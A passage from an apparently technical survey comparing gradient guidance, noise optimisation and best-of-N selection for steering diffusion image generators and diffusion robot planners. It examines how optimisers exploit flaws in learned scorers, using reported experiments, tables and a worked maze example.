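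The two methods also ended at very different distances from the base model. Zhai and colleagues report Aesthetic Scores of 6.04, 6.08 and 6.11 for best-of-30, best-of-40 and best-of-50, which fit a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.33 around the average without selection. On that distribution, DNO's 9.04 is 11 standard deviations above the average, so by Mroueh's limit on the average score, its outputs are at least about 60 nats from the base model's. Best-of-50 moves at most 2.9 nats. The 60 is rough because the fit relies on scores near the middle of the distribution, but no correction would bring the two methods close together.

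MIRA's Aesthetic Score of 5.65 is low for a related reason. The same curve predicts about that score for the best of three plain pictures, which take under ten seconds to make, while MIRA takes five minutes. MIRA followed the prompt better than best-of-50, with a CLIPScore of 26.0 against 24.1 (DNO had 23.0), so the judge may have preferred MIRA for reasons that have little to do with the scorer MIRA was optimising.

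The darkness objective shows the value of flexibility, since plain sampling rarely makes dark pictures and best-of-50 could not change that much. By the same kind of estimate, MIRA's score of 0.89 lies nearly seven standard deviations above the plain average, which requires a distance of more than 20 nats from the base model. A method that regularly makes pictures the base model would almost never make cannot stay close to it. Zhai and colleagues plot near-zero drift for MIRA, but they measure it with their own stand-in, and it can't be the distance from the base model in the darkness runs.

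Noise optimisation is not always the more flexible method either. On HPSv2, best-of-50 raised the score from 0.278 to 0.321 in 1.6 minutes, while DNO reached only 0.287 in five minutes.

Zhai and colleagues also compared MIRA with best-of-50 at equal running time. GPT-4o preferred MIRA on 24 of 45 prompts for the Aesthetic Score, which is close to chance, but on 36 for darkness and 37 for brightness. Against DAS, a particle method, MIRA won only 17 of 45 on aesthetics. GPT-4o was instructed to avoid overly vibrant colours and completely white or black pictures, which are the failures MIRA was designed to prevent. The volunteers had no such instructions, but they compared MIRA only with gradient methods.

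### Optimise one scorer, watch the others

An easier check than a panel of volunteers is to optimise one scorer and then rate the pictures with others that weren't used in the optimisation. The other scores should rise or hold steady if the pictures really improve, and fall if the method has exploited a quirk of the first scorer.

Ye and colleagues tested spectral evolution search, their gradient-free search over the broad patterns in the starting noise, in five experiments. In each, they optimised one of CLIPScore, PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and the Aesthetic Score and recorded the other four. Their search scored higher than the other methods on the target each time, and generally on the remaining scores as well.

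They take this as proof of real improvement, but the evidence is weaker than that because the scorers are closely related. HPSv2 and PickScore are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP, the network behind CLIPScore, and the Aesthetic Score is a small network on top of CLIP's features. Scorers with a common origin can miss the same defects. On the 202 pairs of sound and defective pictures that Hong and colleagues assembled, the Aesthetic Score rated the sound picture higher in only 84, fewer than the 101 expected by chance, and HPS did about as well as chance. A search could therefore fill its pictures with duplicated limbs without lowering most of these scores.

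The test also leaves out gradient methods. Ye and colleagues excluded DNO from their main comparisons because its quality was unstable, which they illustrate with separate images. With PickScore as the scorer, four SDXL examples scored between 25.1 and 26.8 after 30 steps, while best-of-200 averaged 23.8. As the scores rose, unnatural patterns spread through the fine textures. Ye and colleagues attribute this to scorers being too sensitive to fine detail, and say their method avoids the problem by freezing the fine part of the noise.

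This explanation fits poorly with their main finding, that changes to the fine part of the starting noise barely affect the picture. If so, it would be hard to create textures by using a gradient to change the starting noise alone. The textures more likely come from the later noise, because the runs by Zhai and colleagues adjusted the noise at every step, and the network has few steps left to remove noise added near the end. It would be useful to know whether DNO still ruins textures when it changes only the starting noise.

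### Exploitation without a gradient

Several results suggest that access to the gradient is not the main cause of exploitation, because methods that use only the score's value also exploit it. Ramesh and Mardani's ε-greedy search, which uses no derivatives, made pictures nearly blank white when the score was brightness. Zhai and colleagues ran DNO on JPEG compressibility, which has no usable derivative because JPEG rounds its values, and the picture also faded until it was almost blank.

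The most thorough evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which samples images, scores them and adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring images more likely, without ever differentiating the scorer. Hong and colleagues used it to train Janus-Pro, a model that generates images token by token, on a preference scorer (HPS), an object detector, a vision-language model that checks whether the image matches the prompt, and HPS combined with the detector. They tracked eight scores during training.

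Each run mostly improved the kind of score it was trained on and hurt others. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well, and the other scores collapsed soon after step 1,200. Training on the detector or the vision-language model produced plain pictures centred on one object, with lower aesthetic scores. Distorted and duplicated objects appeared in every run, including the one that combined two scorers.

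Training the larger of two Janus-Pro models on HPS raised GPT-4o's grade for aesthetics from 0.55 to 0.65, but lowered its grades for realism from 0.55 to 0.47 and for consistency with the prompt from 0.43 to 0.42. All three grades rose for the smaller model, which started much lower. Exploitation of the scorer seems to matter most once the model has made the easy improvements.

Hong and colleagues mention a hypothesis from earlier work on reinforcement learning that methods with direct access to the scorer's gradient are more prone to exploit the scorer. They did not test it. Reinforcement learning also changes the network's weights, which can move the model further from the base model than any method that leaves the weights unchanged. The results from Hong and colleagues show that exploitation can occur without a gradient, but can't show how much a gradient adds.

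A better scorer did help. Hong and colleagues wrote a prompt that makes a vision-language model look for visual defects, and an automatic procedure refined it on about 200 labelled pictures. The resulting scorer picked the sound picture in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to HPS during training raised the larger model's realism grade from 0.47 to 0.66, well above its starting level, but lost some of the aesthetic gain.

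The other standard remedy is to limit distance from the base model. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained diffusion models by reinforcement learning with and without such a limit, in the form of a KL penalty. The penalty slowed the rise of the score, but when the two runs reached similar scores, their pictures showed similar shortcuts, such as missing backgrounds or a few recurring styles. This suggests that the penalty delays exploitation without preventing it, though they describe the result only in words and give no figures for it. Optimising a second scorer alongside the first also delayed the shortcuts, but they still recommend stopping training early.

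If exploitation depends mostly on how high the score has gone, DNO's bad pictures at an Aesthetic Score of 9.04 are weak evidence that gradients are to blame, since any method that reached that score might produce equally bad pictures. Best-of-N would then be safer because it is a weaker optimiser, which would need an impossible number of samples to score that high.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

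Separating the effect of gradients from the amount of optimisation requires comparing methods at equal compute, equal score or equal KL divergence from the base model. Comparing at equal compute shows which method works better on a given budget, but the stronger optimiser will usually reach a higher score, so the comparison mixes exploitation with optimisation strength. Comparing at equal score avoids this. If two methods reach the same score and people prefer the pictures from one of them, the other got more of its score from the scorer's errors. Comparing at equal KL shows how much each method improves the outputs for the same divergence from the base model. In every case, something other than the scorer has to judge the outputs.

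| Comparison | What it compares | Held equal | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues, main test | MIRA and DNO | Rounds of optimisation | Volunteers, GPT-4o |
| Zhai and colleagues, timed test | MIRA and best-of-50 | Running time | GPT-4o |
| Ye and colleagues | Gradient-free searches and best-of-N | Number of scored pictures | Four other scorers |
| Lee and Lee | Guidance on different generators | Accuracy on a second classifier | Distance from real photographs |
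| Liang and colleagues, training | With and without a KL penalty | Score | Inspection of pictures |
| Liang and colleagues, steering | Critic gradient and best-of-N | Nominal sampling budget | None besides the scorer |

The last row illustrates the problem. Liang and colleagues trained a critic, a network that predicts the final score from a half-finished picture, and used its gradient to steer sampling. A single steered picture scored higher on HPSv2.1 than best-of-N with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but lower with the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5. Combining steering with best-of-N gave the highest score on both models. Because HPSv2.1 was also the target, these scores can't show how much of the gain was exploitation.

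None of the rows compares a gradient method with selection at the same score. The closest case is in the timings that Kim and colleagues published with Best-of-N Guidance. DATE, a gradient method, reached almost the same ImageReward as picking the better of two plain samples, but selection gained about twice as much on GenEval, which was not used for steering. Universal guidance, another gradient method, raised ImageReward but lowered GenEval relative to plain sampling.

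This modestly supports the claim that gradients exploit the scorer more. The evidence comes from one small generator that predicts noise, the type whose clean estimates are least reliable. Both gradient methods score the clean estimate, so some of the shortfall may be approximation error rather than exploitation. The evidence also covers only small gains, because at high enough scores there are no best-of-N results to compare with.

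In theory, guidance could exploit a wrong scorer more than selection does, even without approximation error. Ideal guidance samples from the reward-tilted distribution, which in the bell-curve example produced extreme scores far more often than best-of-16 did. If the scorer's worst mistakes lie among those extremes, guidance will return them more often.

The comparisons between gradients and selection also come from researchers promoting their own methods. Zhai and colleagues tuned the strength of MIRA's penalty separately for each scorer and mostly ran the other methods on default settings. They note that stopping the optimisation early would also improve agreement with the prompt but lower the score, yet they ran DNO for the full 50 rounds in their comparison. If DNO were stopped when it reached MIRA's score of 5.65, its results might look much like MIRA's.

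None of the comparisons in the table holds the KL divergence equal. For guidance with a stochastic sampler, the calculation is not hard. Each guided step shifts the centre of a bell curve of width c_t by λ_t · ∇r, and two bell curves of equal width c whose centres are a apart have a divergence of a²/(2c²). Adding up the steps gives

KL ≤ average of Σ λ_t² · |∇r(m(y_t))|² / (2c_t²)

where m(y_t) is the clean estimate and the average runs over guided samples. The sum measures the whole path from noise to picture, so it is an upper limit for the finished pictures. A tester could lower the guidance strength until the sum reached 1.84 nats, the distance of best-of-16, and show both sets of pictures to people. Spread evenly over 30 steps, that allows a shift of only 0.35 standard deviations of the added noise per step.

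## Plans that are carried out

A real or simulated robot can carry out a plan, and a tester can add up the reward it earns. If a scorer overrates the plan, the earned reward is lower than predicted. Pictures have no comparable test, so only other scorers and people's votes can be used to check their quality.

### From recordings to a plan

A diffusion planner, trained on recorded movements, produces a table in which each column gives the robot's state at one moment (such as its position and joint angles) and, in some versions, the action it takes. To make a plan, the planner sets the first column to the robot's current state, fills the other columns with Gaussian noise and denoises them. The robot takes the first action, and the planner makes a new plan from the robot's new state.

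The true objective is the *return*, the sum of future rewards, in which later rewards usually count for less:

R = r₀ + γ · r₁ + γ² · r₂ + …

In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) set the discount factor γ to 0.997 for a robot arm in a kitchen, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5% as much as an immediate one. In their mazes, the robot loses a point at every step, so the quickest route scores highest.

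The scorer, which planning papers call a value function or critic, is a network that predicts a plan's return. It learns from the same recordings as the planner, without trial runs (offline reinforcement learning), so its ratings of movements unlike the recorded ones are guesses.

### Three ways to ask for a high return

Diffuser, which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses gradient guidance. At each denoising step, the sampler shifts the plan in the direction that raises the predicted return. The scorer learns from noisy plans, so it can rate a partly denoised plan directly. This avoids backpropagating through the generator, the step that uses the most compute in image guidance.

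The guidance still isn't exact. With the usual squared-error training, the scorer predicts the average return of the plans that a noisy plan could become, but exact guidance needs the average of the exponential of the return. In the door example, guidance from this scorer would correctly stop pushing when the red and blue doors score the same, but when blue scores higher, it would still push about 2.5 times too hard from the purple midpoint.

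Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?*, build the objective into training. Their Decision Diffuser learns to generate movements for a given return, scaled from 0 to 1. To get a good plan, the user requests a return of 1, and the sampler exaggerates the effect of this request, as text-to-image models do with a prompt. The planner generates only states, and a second network infers the action that leads from each state to the next. The method uses no scorer, so scorer errors can't affect its plans, but a user can't add a new objective without further training. Lu and colleagues also found that always requesting a return of 1 can produce unrealistic or unstable plans. The request stays fixed even though the return still available changes as a task proceeds.

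The third way is best-of-N. Lu and colleagues draw 50 plans from the unsteered planner, keep the one with the highest score, and use a separate network to turn its first move into an action. They call this planner Diffusion Veteran.

### Fifty plans against one steered plan

Lu and colleagues trained and tested more than 6,000 models, mostly on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded movements with matching simulated tasks. In Maze2D, an agent navigates a flat maze. In AntMaze, a legged robot must walk through a maze, and in Kitchen, a robot arm completes several chores. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert controller, though a planner can score above 100.

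They tuned the strength of gradient guidance separately for each task, between 0.001 and 10. For return conditioning, they tuned the strength (1 to 6) and the requested return (0.5 to 1.5). Selection used 50 candidates and needed no such tuning. They also varied the *stride*, the number of time steps between one planned state and the next. The table gives each method's average at its best stride.

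| Method | Maze2D | AntMaze | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan, no steering | 58.8 | 68.3 | 64.5 |
| Gradient guidance | 127.3 | 71.3 | 62.3 |
| Conditioning on return | 93.5 | 57.1 | 88.6 |
| Best of 50 | 163.6 | 83.2 | 83.8 |

Selection beat gradient guidance in all three groups. In Kitchen, gradient guidance did no better than an unsteered plan, and return conditioning did best. Lu and colleagues suggest that selection works best when the recordings contain many near-optimal movements. The maze recordings contain many, while most of the Kitchen recordings are mediocre. This fits the 1/p law, since a planner trained on mediocre movements rarely produces an excellent one to select.

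Selection also did poorly in AntMaze when the planned states were close together. At a stride of 5, the top-ranked of 50 plans averaged 29.6, compared with 41.4 for a single unselected plan. In one of the large mazes, the selected plan scored 2.6 and the unselected one 16.8. Drawing more plans would not have helped at this stride, because the plans the scorer ranked highest were worse than random ones.

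Lu and colleagues then repeated the comparison on eight tasks with a simulated robot hand, such as driving a nail or turning a pen. Selection averaged 69.5, return conditioning 67.7, gradient guidance 62.0 and unsteered planning 60.9. Selection's lead over return conditioning was slight, and conditioning did best on some individual tasks.

The comparison favours selection in two ways. First, Lu and colleagues found their best overall design, which used selection, and then changed one component at a time, so the other components were already suited to selection. Second, selecting from 50 plans of 20 steps each takes 1,000 network calls per decision, while generating one plan takes 20.

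Diffuser's published AntMaze average of 13.3 doesn't show that gradient guidance works poorly either, because gradient guidance scored 71.3 on the planner of Lu and colleagues. That planner has a different network, longer strides and a separate action network. Most of the improvement over Diffuser therefore came from the planner's design, and selection added the last 12 points.

### Learning which noise to start from

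Ki, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object to drawing dozens of plans at every step because it takes a lot of compute and because selecting from many plans can favor ones that the scorer overrates. Their method, prior guidance, leaves the planner unchanged and replaces this search with a small network, trained in advance, that chooses a distribution of starting noise for each robot state so that ordinary denoising gives a good plan.

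The training objective is the plan's predicted return minus α times the divergence between the learned noise and ordinary Gaussian noise. With a deterministic sampler, if each plan comes from only one starting noise, the divergence between the two sets of plans equals the divergence between the two noise distributions. For Gaussians this has a simple formula. If the learned distribution of one noise value has mean μ and standard deviation s, its KL divergence from ordinary noise is

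(μ² + s² − 1)/2 − ln s

and the total is the sum over all the values. Image methods usually lack such a direct measure of distance. The equality is only approximate for a sampler with 20 steps, as Ki and colleagues acknowledge. By default they penalise the reverse divergence, which punishes the loss of ordinary plans more heavily, though the two versions scored within about seven points of each other in every group of tasks.

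To avoid differentiating the return through all the denoising steps, Ki and colleagues train another scorer that predicts the return directly from the starting noise. This barely changed the results. On AntMaze, for instance, the average was 83.4 with this scorer and 84.0 without it.

They compared prior guidance with their own version of the selection planner, which they trained five times for each task. The last column covers simulated running and hopping.

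| Method | Maze2D | AntMaze | Kitchen | Locomotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plan | 39.7 | 71.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 |
| Best of 5 | 125.4 | 79.1 | 71.4 | 80.4 |
| Best of 10 | 141.9 | 79.0 | 75.5 | 81.2 |
| Best of 50 | 158.5 | 79.9 | 74.8 | 83.0 |
| Best of 500 | 164.2 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 83.8 |
| Prior guidance | 164.6 | 83.4 | 81.3 | 84.6 |

Prior guidance came first in every column while making only one plan per decision, which helps a robot that has to react quickly. Its lead in quality is less certain, because Ki and colleagues chose α separately for each task, from values between 0.001 and 50, and report the best result. Each row of the table, by contrast, uses the same N for every task. Choosing the best N for each task would raise selection's scores to 82.7 on AntMaze and 77.0 on Kitchen, cutting prior guidance's lead to less than a point on AntMaze and about four points on Kitchen.

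Retraining also affects the score. On one Kitchen task, best-of-50 scored 94.0 in tests by Lu and colleagues and 76.2 in tests by Ki and colleagues, who used the same design. The first score has an error of only 0.3, but this covers variation between test runs, not between training runs.

Choosing the best of five plans gives most of the gain from selection. In all three groups, its results are also close to or above those Lu and colleagues got with gradient guidance, although the implementations differ.

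### Goals that the recordings don't cover

In all these tests, the recordings came with rewards for the task itself. A user may instead want something new, such as a detour to pick up an object. Jeon, Min and Park (2025), in *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner*, test this case with objectives written by hand and no training for the new task. Their method combines sampling and gradients:

1. Generate a group of plans, pushing them apart during denoising so that they cover different possibilities.
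2. For each plan, pick a random moment, keep everything before it and add some noise to the rest.
3. Denoise the rest again in a few steps, guided by the gradient of the objective.
4. Score all the plans, old and new, and keep the best.

The pushing in step 1 changes only the parts of the state that the objective doesn't depend on. In a block-stacking task, for example, it varies the arm's joint angles, because the objective depends only on where the blocks are.

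One test involves placing blocks where there are two good spots, a broad area of moderate reward and a narrow area of high reward. A gradient that starts from random noise usually leads to the broad area. One guided plan from Diffuser scored 31.1, selection among several plans scored 35.7, and the tree method scored 66.8. The tree method fell to 35.5 without steps 2 and 3, but still reached 66.6 without pushing the plans apart. Nearly all the gain therefore came from using the gradient to improve complete plans, rather than from making the first group more varied.

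In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of gold on the way to its goal, the single guided plan averaged 6.8, selection 21.1 and the tree method 43.7. The gap between selection and the tree method was much smaller for a walking robot that had to visit several goals, where selection found 61.3% of them and the tree method 66.1%.

These results favour combining selection with gradients over using either alone, but they can't show which of the two works better. Diffuser made one plan, while the other methods made between 6 and 256, depending on the task. Jeon and colleagues also class selection as a guided method, so its candidates may already have followed the gradient. They designed the two-spot test themselves to expose methods that settle on the nearest good outcome, and they acknowledge that the tree takes extra compute.

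Diffusion-ES, a 2024 planner for simulated driving, follows a similar loop without a gradient. It scores a group of plans, keeps the best, adds a little noise to them, denoises them and repeats. The objective can therefore be any program that returns a number, such as one that scores plans against traffic rules. As in other local searches, the N-fold ceiling doesn't apply, but denoising pulls each altered plan back towards recorded driving.

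Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for adding noise back between gradient steps. They prove that, as the number of denoising steps approaches infinity, repeated guidance with added noise becomes a form of Langevin sampling, a random walk that drifts towards probable, high-scoring outputs.

### A path through the wall

Suppose that, from a certain point in a maze, a planner produces a quick open route 20% of the time and a slow detour almost all the rest of the time. One plan in 1,000 cuts straight through a wall. No recorded robot did this, so the scorer has no example of what happens. It has learned that being near the goal means few steps remain, so it gives the wall path a score of 1.3 because that path reaches the goal soonest. It correctly scores the open route 1 and the detour 0.6. A robot that tries the wall path gets stuck and receives no reward.

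| Plans drawn | Chance of picking the wall path | Average score | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 39% | 1.12 | 0.61 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 1.30 | 0.01 |

Ki and colleagues show this failure in a large simulated maze, where selecting among 500 or 5,000 plans yields paths unlike any recorded one because the scorer overrates them. Their AntMaze and Kitchen scores fit this pattern, with best-of-500 doing worse than best-of-50. On one AntMaze task, the average score was 66.6 with one plan, 86.4 with the best of five and 62.2 with the best of 500.

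In the large flat maze, though, the return did not fall at N = 500, probably because the robot follows only the start of each plan before the planner makes another. A wall crossing near the end of a plan does no harm until the robot reaches it, so frequent replanning may hide some of the scorer's mistakes.

With ideal gradient guidance, which samples from the reward-tilted distribution, the average return in the wall example peaks at about 0.90, near λ = 8, where 4.5% of the plans go through the wall. At λ = 20, 67% of the plans go through the wall and the return drops to 0.33. Selection does better here because the wall path is rare and best-of-20 can make it at most 20 times as common. Practical guidance could do worse than the ideal. It moves the points of an ordinary path towards the goal, so a strong push can move a path that goes around the wall into the wall, even if the planner would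 almost never have drawn the resulting path. The planner's denoising counteracts this push, and the guidance strength determines which effect is larger.

Conditioning on return avoids the scorer's mistake because the planner learns from the returns that robots received in recorded runs. Requesting a return of 1 should mostly produce the open route. No recorded run has a return of 1.3, so requesting that could produce almost any plan.

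The path that prior guidance favors depends on α, the weight on its KL penalty. Concentrating on the noise that produces the open route requires a KL divergence of ln 5 = 1.6 nats, and concentrating on the wall path requires ln 1,000 = 6.9. The wall path's extra score of 0.3 outweighs this difference only if α is below about 0.06. This assumes the usual KL divergence and learned noise that can take any shape, whereas Ki and colleagues use a Gaussian. In their tests, scores fell steeply when the penalty was too weak. In one of the large AntMaze tasks, prior guidance scored 76.0 with α = 10 and 21.8 with α = 0.1, far below the 78.8 of a single unselected plan.

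The tree method would have the same problem if it used this scorer. It spreads the plans apart, which makes unusual ones more common, then uses the gradient to pull new versions towards the goal, and finally picks the plan with the highest score. The extra denoising may repair some wall crossings before that final choice. Zhang and colleagues' search restarts when a plan's score drops, so a path through a wall would never trigger a restart, because its score is high. Their mazes avoid the problem because the scorer penalises any point inside a wall. Such a rule is easy to write for a maze, where the walls are known in advance, but much harder for a kitchen, where nobody can list every way a movement might go wrong.
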